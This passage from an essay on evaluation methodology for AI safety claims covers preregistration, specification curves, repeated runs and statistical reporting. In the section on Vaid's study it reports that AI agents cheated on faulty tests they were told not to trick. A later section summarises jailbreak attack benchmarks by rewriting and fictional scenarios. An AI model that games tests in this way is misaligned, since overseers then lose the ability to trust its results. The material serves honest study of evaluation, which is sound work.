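The template allows a staged plan for studies that have to adapt as they go. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20 percent and switches to harder items if it is above 90 percent. A safety evaluator could similarly commit, before the rehearsal, to raising the memory limit if more than 5 percent of rehearsal episodes crash.

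### One question, 2,430 settings

To show how much such choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The experiment covered 2,430 settings, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

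The models' anchoring scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, meaning the effect was stronger than is usual in humans. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, show human-like anchoring in all three and present this as a robustness check. Another researcher could pick settings that show no anchoring.

Vaccaro displays the scores as a *specification curve*, which sorts the results from every combination of a listed set of choices. A reader can see whether a finding appears under most combinations or only a few.

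The 2,430 settings do not all measure the same thing. Models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and an anchor may work when the question mentions it directly but not when it appears in passing. Most researchers would also average the five questions, which would leave 486 settings and probably a narrower range of results. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The experiment shows that selecting settings could produce opposite conclusions, but not how often researchers do this.

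### A large registered study and its changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. The study's plan is on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Six models answered items from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold gives the model simple tools in a loop, another has a critic review its first answer, and the third, map-reduce, splits each item into sub-questions and combines the answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Most items are multiple-choice questions, so the study tests answers given through scaffolds, not harmful actions by agents.

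Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded responses, 2,000 were sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered as negligible. Without that margin, an author could decide after seeing the result whether to call it harm or no meaningful difference. Gringras also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and reported that only one held.

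The registered items for sycophancy asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models, so they did not test safety. Gringras had already begun collecting data with them when the mistake was found. An addendum to the plan added 500 items that do test sycophancy, and the original items became a control for whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall.

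A benchmark added after data collection has started deserves suspicion, because an author could keep adding benchmarks until one gives the desired answer. Here the added sycophancy benchmark did not create the main finding. Map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, in the safe direction, so the overall drop would have been larger without it, at roughly 9 points. But only one of the four predictions held, and it depends on the added benchmark because it was about sycophancy, where the critic scaffold improved the score by 2.1 points.

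Gringras lists nine departures from the preregistered plan, four of which the current version of the paper reverses. The others include a sixth model, a different statistical model and a configuration error that capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. The cap may have made scaffolds look less safe, because unreadable multiple-choice answers counted as unsafe. Under that rule, the tool loop lowered Gemini's score on multiple-choice items by 1.6 points, but it raised the score by 0.6 points when Gringras excluded unreadable answers.

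The plan listed 29 analytic choices and called for 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of them. Gringras's main specification curve varies three: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 resulting combinations. The critic scaffold's effect was significant in 15 and the tool loop's in 12.

A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 combinations, of which 256 include map-reduce. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of those, or 91 percent. The critic scaffold significantly improved safety in 74 percent of combinations, although the main analysis had found a slight decline. An author free to pick one analysis could have reported that the critic scaffold either improved or lowered safety.

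Neither curve covers the original plan. Even two options for each of the 29 choices would give more than 500 million combinations, so any author has to sample them. Selection can also enter through that sample, and a plan that names the exact combinations would prevent this.

The preregistered plan called for a language model to judge whether answers on the refusal benchmark were refusals. An earlier version of the paper used a search for telltale words and phrases instead. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four. Under the registered judge, a 14.2-point drop on one measure for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and an apparent information leakage rate fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent.

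Gringras used the wrong scoring rule despite the plan, but the plan made it possible to identify the departure and specified the method to return to. Without it, the paper would have had two scoring rules with different results and no independent reason to prefer either.

A second plan, for a follow-up experiment, had less effect. It called for fresh items, but all 600 items Gringras used were also in the main study. Gringras also did not run the registered tests, and presents the results as purely descriptive. Readers could not have learned any of this from the registration number alone, so someone has to compare the plan with the paper.

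### Registering one experiment after another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, registered 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked in. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructions not to trick the test. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

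Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code. The protocol also gave a prediction interval for each hypothesis, the range in which the result was expected to fall. This is a stricter commitment than predicting only that one group will cheat more. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition. Vaid chose this number by running simulations based on the cheating rates in earlier experiments. Each amendment has a date and a stated reason.

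Vaid could still follow up on surprising results after registering experiments. In one experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record failed to reduce cheating. In the next, a warning in the team chat did reduce it. Vaid then registered an experiment that compared the two directly, as a confirmatory test of what had been an exploratory idea.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own repository and plans to release them with the published article, so outsiders cannot yet check them. A repository is also weaker evidence of a date than a public registry, because whoever controls it can rewrite its history. Second, Vaid planned the pooled analysis only after the experiments, though the method was written down before the first pooled model was fitted. The paper therefore treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory. In the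 pooled analysis, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. The distinction hardly matters to the conclusion for an effect this large, but it could decide a claim about a gain of 2 points.

### Cheap reruns and open code

Vaccaro answers Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), who argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that preregistration makes sense when experiments have high fixed costs, but that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds" to run.

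One group of researchers regards the use of language models to simulate people as closer to economic theory than to empirical research, and expects studies of real people to confirm the results. Because reruns are cheap, they could also check their own work. They took a survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm and repeated it in ten other languages, with ten alternative wordings, and with ten more designed to change the answer. The link between political views and judgements of fairness mostly held.

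Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of settings without leaving a record. Reviews of published studies pose a similar problem, since anyone can reanalyse the literature almost for free. Registries for such reviews now have wide support.

The reply is right about the researcher's temptation, but the objection is still reasonable when readers can also rerun the experiment for a dollar, because an independent rerun with settings the reader chooses is better evidence than a plan. Readers can rarely do this for agent-safety claims. Running hundreds of long tasks costs far more than a dollar, and outsiders cannot retrain a company's model with five seeds or test one that it has not released.

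Vaccaro argues that open code is not enough without preregistration, though some machine-learning researchers would rely on it alone. Others can use the code to reproduce the published result, but they cannot see from it which prompts, models and scoring rules the researcher tried first. Reviewers rarely have the time or money to search for settings where the finding fails. Code and raw responses are still necessary, because without them nobody can check whether a developer followed the registered plan.

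### Arbitrary settings and lost discoveries

Any single registered setting is somewhat arbitrary. A defence may work in the chosen scaffold and fail in another, and a developer may know this before writing the plan. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register a set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. For example, they could report the average or the worst case.

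That helps, but the set quickly becomes too large for one researcher to run, as Gringras's unfinished curve shows. The objection therefore still limits the claim. The refund plan would fairly test one training method on one base model in one scaffold, but its result might not hold elsewhere.

Others worry that preregistration discourages discovery. Vaccaro replies that it only requires researchers to label exploration as such. The studies by Gringras and Vaid support this. In one of Gringras's most striking results, changing questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras designed this experiment after the main study and fixed the design before collecting the data, but still calls the experiment exploratory because the idea came from the main study's results.

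Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistration becomes prestigious, supervisors may steer students toward questions with predictable answers. They cite a study of how a language model transfers knowledge between languages, in which the researchers could hardly have foreseen which patterns would matter. Allowing exploratory research doesn't address this concern, which is about what journals and employers reward. Nobody has measured whether this steering happens in AI research.

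A public prediction can also force its author to narrow a claim, which is part of its purpose. Because of the plan, Khurdi had to narrow a favoured claim about false refusals from agents in general to one family of models.

### Whether to require it

Søgaard and colleagues present the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. They assume a demanding form of it, in which reviewers approve the plan before experiments begin. One speaker warns that researchers might register an idea to claim it and then never do the work, which would discourage others from trying it. Another risk is that researchers who have publicly predicted a result may try harder to find it. The paper offers no measurements of these incentives in language research.

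They oppose a general requirement mainly because stricter checks reduce false positives but also cause researchers to miss real effects. In most language research, they argue, a false positive wastes computing power and working hours until someone corrects it. They would require preregistration only for confirmatory work where society can tolerate little risk, such as tools that support medical or legal decisions.

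Claims about agent safety often fit that exception. A company may give an agent access to customers' accounts because a defence appeared to work, and customers could be harmed before anyone repeats the test. By this reasoning, a developer who cites a safety gain to justify deployment should have registered the test, while a researcher looking for new kinds of misbehaviour need not. The requirement could also be lighter than the one Søgaard and colleagues criticize, since a time-stamped plan does not need a reviewer's approval. Still, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but associated it with more stress and longer projects.

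### What a time stamp cannot rule out

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the plan came before the experiment. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. The registry entry would look the same whether he examined one soldier, registered a hypothesis and tested it on the other nine, or examined all ten first and then registered what he had found.

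They add that registering before the data exist works only once per dataset, and few language studies create a new dataset. Agent benchmarks have the same problem, because developers can download a public benchmark and run it privately as often as they like.

The effect of private pilot runs depends on what the developer does next. If the developer registers a plan, makes one new run and publishes it, earlier lucky runs of the same agent do not bias the result, because the new run tests the agent independently. Secret runs that the developer used to choose among versions of a defence can still bias a registered test on the same tasks. If the developer presents an old run as the result of the new plan, preregistration provides no protection.

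A team could also register five plans for five defences and publish only the one that worked. Anyone who checked the registry would see that four results were missing if it made every plan public immediately, but not if it let researchers keep plans private.

Under Vaccaro's pilot disclosure and attestation, a developer who hides pilot runs has to make a false statement, which makes the consequences of getting caught worse. Both measures still depend on honesty, as Vaccaro acknowledges. To rule out secret trial runs on the test itself, an outside evaluator would have to write the tasks after the developer registers the plan and freezes the agent, keep them private and run the agent. The evaluator would also have to publish how many agents the developer submitted, because otherwise the developer could submit five and report only the best.

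## Reporting every run and its spread

Readers of a preregistered plan know how many runs the developer intended to make, but they still need to know what happened in each one. A full report gives:

- how many runs the developer started, finished and excluded, with a reason for each exclusion
- the score of every finished run
- the mean score, with an interval for its uncertainty
- the outcome of each task in each run
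- how the developer chose the final version of the agent, including how many versions it tried
- the score of at least one fresh run made after that choice.

Readers need every run and the spread for the baseline too. They also need to know the test conditions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask for software versions, resource budgets, retry policies and scoring rules in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Memory limits should also be reported, since computing resources alone moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment.

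### Ten runs, reported twice

Suppose a developer adds a defence to the refund agent and runs the agent ten times on 200 tasks. The unsafe rates are 9.5, 11.0, 8.5, 10.0, 6.5, 9.0, 10.5, 8.0, 9.5 and 8.5 percent. One run without the defence gives 10.0 percent.

A developer who reports only the best run can write that the defence cut the unsafe rate from 10.0 to 6.5 percent. Readers will conclude that it prevents about a third of the agent's unsafe behaviour. A full report of the same work looks like this.

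| Item | Full report |
|---|---|
| Runs | 12 started, 10 finished. One stopped before its first episode because of a wrong password, and one when a server failed after 40 episodes, 7 of them unsafe |
| Mean unsafe rate | 9.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 8.2 to 10.0 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs |
| Undefended agent | Ten runs, with a mean of 9.8 percent and a standard deviation of 1.3 points |
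| Change | A fall of 0.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 0.5 |
| Outcomes by task | 164 tasks safe in all ten runs, 8 unsafe in all ten, 28 mixed |
| Choice of defence | The best of four wordings on 50 practice tasks |
| Fresh test | All ten runs came after that choice |

Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 0.41 points. Multiplying that by 2.26, the t value for ten runs at 95 percent confidence, gives an interval of about ±0.9 points around the mean.

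Readers of the full report see a reduction of about 7 percent instead of 35, and the defence may have no effect. They can also check the effect of the exclusions. Adding the 40 episodes from the interrupted run would raise the mean only to 9.3 percent. The full report also shows the developer that the defence failed every time on eight tasks, which are the obvious place to look for a flaw.

### How many runs a claim needs

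The developer could have worked out in advance how small a gain ten runs would detect. The number of runs needed for each agent is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_1+z_2)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, and δ is the smallest true difference the developer wants to detect. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 percent. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of δ. It is 0.84 for 80 percent power.

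The formula comes from the standard deviation of the difference between two averages of *n* runs, which is σ√(2/*n*). A measured difference is significant if it exceeds *z*₁ of these standard deviations. For it to pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be *z*₂ standard deviations above the threshold. Setting δ equal to (*z*₁ + *z*₂)σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the formula.

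With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain requires 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same numbers in a table that covers the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
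| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The same formula gives a multiplier of 16 at 80 percent power, as in the flight-delay study, and 21 at 90 percent power, as for trained models.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low for a developer who doesn't already know σ, because one run gives no estimate of the spread and two runs give a very poor one. The formula also assumes that run scores are roughly normal. Scores in 11 of the 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were consistent with this, but ten runs are only enough to detect a large departure from normality.

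*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting δ to the smallest change that would alter a decision, and writing it down before the results arrive. It also cites advice to estimate the spread from at least 20 pilot runs, since a small pilot can underestimate it. For the refund defence, detecting a true gain of 0.7 points would take about 55 runs of each agent. If only a 2-point gain would justify the defence, about seven runs of each would be enough. The interval from the ten runs already just excludes a gain that large on these tasks.

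Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, greedy decoding removes the variation between repeated answers to the same question. But it triples the minimum variance achievable by repeated sampling at the original temperature, because questions that the model would answer either way about equally often now always get the same answer.

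### Why the task is the unit

More runs reduce the noise from rerunning the same tasks, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Miller's formulas cover both, and give the uncertainty in the average score across the whole pool of requests that the 200 tasks represent. The paper is about language models answering questions, but the mathematics also applies to agents performing tasks.

The ten episodes on each task share its difficulty, so the 2,000 refund episodes are not independent observations. If the agent has misbehaved on a task nine times, the tenth episode adds little information about the pool. Treating the episodes as independent would ignore this and give a standard error of √(0.091 × 0.909 / 2,000), or 0.6 points. Miller's method is to average the outcomes on each task first and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

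| What the developer wants to know | Calculated from | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate on these 200 tasks | Spread of the 10 run scores | 0.4 points |
| Unsafe rate on requests of this kind | Spread of the 200 task averages | 1.6 points |
| Neither | 2,000 episodes treated as independent | 0.6 points |

The mistaken calculation overstates the uncertainty about the fixed tasks. It also understates the uncertainty about the wider pool, where the 95 percent interval is about 5.9 to 12.3 percent.

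Each additional repeat of a task reduces the variance of the score by less. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. In that example, no number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps much more. For each task, subtract one agent's unsafe rate from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the differences. This gives

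$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' rates across tasks. If ρ is 0.9 for the refund agent with and without its defence, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.3 to 0.7 points. When the two standard errors are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller gives a reduction of a third for that case, but this is an arithmetic slip. With the correct value, Miller's example needs about 730 questions to detect a 3-point difference, not 969.

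Pairing works only if both agents receive the same task in the same state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a paired comparison that had to be abandoned after a review found that one agent would get a modified copy of each software project and the other would get the original.

Tasks can also be related to each other. If a developer wrote the 200 refund requests by making ten variants of each of 20 templates, an agent that fails on one variant will probably fail on others. The standard error then has to treat each template as a cluster:

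$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

*N* is the number of tasks, *d*ᵢ is the difference between the agents on task *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference. The inner sum adds up the deviations within one cluster. If they all have the same sign, they add up before being squared, and the standard error grows. On real data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error for DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10 percent for RACE-H, another reading test.

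These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that such methods estimate uncertainty poorly on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest when a run has no failures, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. In that case, it is better to report the upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

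Readers can make these calculations themselves if the developer publishes the outcome of each task in each run. With only one attempt per task, they can't separate the two kinds of noise, which is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* could estimate only the total noise for SWE-bench Verified. More detailed data also make it possible to use more complex statistical models. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a model that estimates the difficulty of each item and how much each source contributes to the variance. They apply it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and find that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

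### A curve of expected best results

A developer who wants to publish a best result can do so honestly by showing how the best depends on the number of attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed this for researchers who train many versions of a model and keep the best. From the scores already in hand, they estimate the expected best of *n* attempts as

$$\sum_v v\left[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right]$$

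where P̂(*V* ≤ *v*) is the share of observed scores at or below *v*. Raised to the power *n*, it is the chance that *n* random draws all come out at or below *v*. Subtracting the chance that they all fall below *v* leaves the chance that the best is exactly *v*. At *n* = 1 the result is the ordinary mean.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased because the formula allows the same score to be drawn twice. The paper derived an unbiased estimate, which averages the best score over every possible set of *n* different runs. For the ten refund runs, where the lowest rate is best, the unbiased estimate gives this curve.

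| Runs made | Expected lowest unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 6.5% |

The original formula would give 7.6 percent for five runs. A reader who sees the curve knows that 6.5 percent took ten runs, and can compare a rival's best of three runs with the curve's value for three, 7.9 percent.

When a developer is choosing among trained models, the curve shows how much extra training runs can improve the best model's score. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers and found that the simpler one had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, while the more complex one scored higher with more. If the runs all come from one finished agent, the curve shows only how much picking the best run can inflate the published score.

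Researchers rarely published enough to draw such a curve. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Ten percent reported the number of trials, and ten percent reported the spread of scores.

### Current recommendations and practice

Attack tests need a similar curve, with the success rate plotted against the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend one in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, after testing eight attacks on three chat models. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while an attack based on a fictional scenario succeeded on 32 percent with only one. When both were allowed up to five responses, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16 percent and the fictional scenario's rose to 66 percent. The researchers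 had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

They ask researchers to record response limits, stopping rules, failed calls, retries and the outcome of every request. An attack with five attempts should be compared with a baseline in which the tester sends the unchanged request five times. They also ask researchers to repeat the full experiment, because many responses within one experiment don't show how much the result would vary between repeats. They did not repeat their own full experiment, so they make no claim of statistical significance.

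Official guidance is less demanding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, the agency's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models, and argue that one run cannot show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails on different ones each time.

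In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to choose a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against budget, and to document any change they make to prompts or scoring, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Those records would show much of the trial and error behind a final score. The guide does not cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, and most agent-safety benchmarks are one or both. It does note that many of its practices also apply to agents.

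AI companies publish error bars, but readers can't always tell what they mean. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrap sampling estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed data. The label doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval, and a 95 percent interval is about twice as wide as a standard error bar. If "within problems" means redrawing attempts while keeping the problems fixed, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Even unclear bars are better than what most research offers, since the same article cites a finding that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

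### The cost of repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are a burden, especially for universities. The 80 runs they made on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU hours, or about 44 per run. At that rate, comparing two agents would take about 790 GPU hours with nine runs each and about 3,150 with 36.

Cost can be a reason to make fewer runs, but it is not a reason to leave completed runs out of a report. A developer who has made ten runs can publish all ten scores for almost nothing, and one who could afford only a single run can say so. Large gains also take few runs to detect.

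Developers can also run fewer episodes by repeating only the tasks whose outcomes vary. In the refund data, 172 of the 200 tasks came out the same way every time. Running every task three times and then giving seven more attempts to each task with mixed results takes about 740 episodes instead of 2,000, but it biases the average even if the developer fixed the rule beforehand. A task that goes wrong 36 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of three safe attempts, and the developer would then record it as always safe. If all 28 tasks whose outcomes varied are like this, the expected unsafe rate is 8.5 percent instead of 9.1.

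The bias disappears if the developer uses old runs only to decide which tasks to repeat and counts only new episodes in the score. After five earlier runs, the developer could attempt each steady task once and each mixed task ten times, then give every task equal weight. That takes about 425 new episodes and is as precise as five full runs, which would take 1,000. The method is better for estimating averages than for detecting rare harms, which may occur on tasks that looked steady.

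### Sensitive records and rare harms

Full transcripts can contain customers' data, working attacks or dangerous instructions. Publishing the tasks lets future models train on them. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to preserve what an audit needs while handling sensitive outputs appropriately.

Most of a full report is not sensitive. A developer can publish the number of runs, their scores and a table of outcomes that identifies tasks only by anonymous numbers, which is enough for every calculation above. The developer can also show the transcripts to an outside auditor and, as with a rollout card, list what it has withheld. Readers who can't see the transcripts still have to trust the auditor's judgment of whether the scoring was right.

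A mean can also hide the worst outcomes. Suppose that in 181 of the 182 unsafe refund episodes the agent issued an improper credit of about $50, and in the other it issued $50,000. The unsafe rate is 9.1 percent, the same as if all 182 credits had been about $50. The Princeton researchers therefore want reports to include the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity. The developer could describe each severe incident separately and state how many episodes were run. One such incident in 2,000 episodes is compatible with an average rate as high as about 1 in 360. Any-failure-in-*k* measures don't solve this problem, because they also count a $50 credit and a $50,000 credit the same way.

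### Runs that stay private

A report that leaves out runs is incomplete, however fully it describes the others. Suppose the developer had run the defended agent 30 times and published a detailed report on ten of those runs. How much the report misleads readers would depend on how the developer chose the ten.

| What the developer publishes from 30 runs | Expected unsafe rate if the true rate is 9.1% |
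|---|---|
| The best single run | 6.4% |
| The average of the ten best runs | 7.7% |
| The best of three ten-run averages, grouped in order | 8.7% |

Averaging limits the bias from selective reporting if the developer has to keep or drop whole batches, but not if it can pick individual runs. Hand-picked runs may be detectable because their scores are too similar. In this example, the ten best runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, while we would expect about 1.2 from their outcomes by task. With only ten runs, a gap of that size is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't enough to conclude that the runs were hand-picked.

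Someone other than the developer has to confirm the number of episodes reported. If the developer uses a model hosted by another company, that company has a record of the calls and could check them against the reported number. A company that tests its own model on its own servers has no such outside record, so an independent evaluator would have to run the tests or inspect the company's logs.
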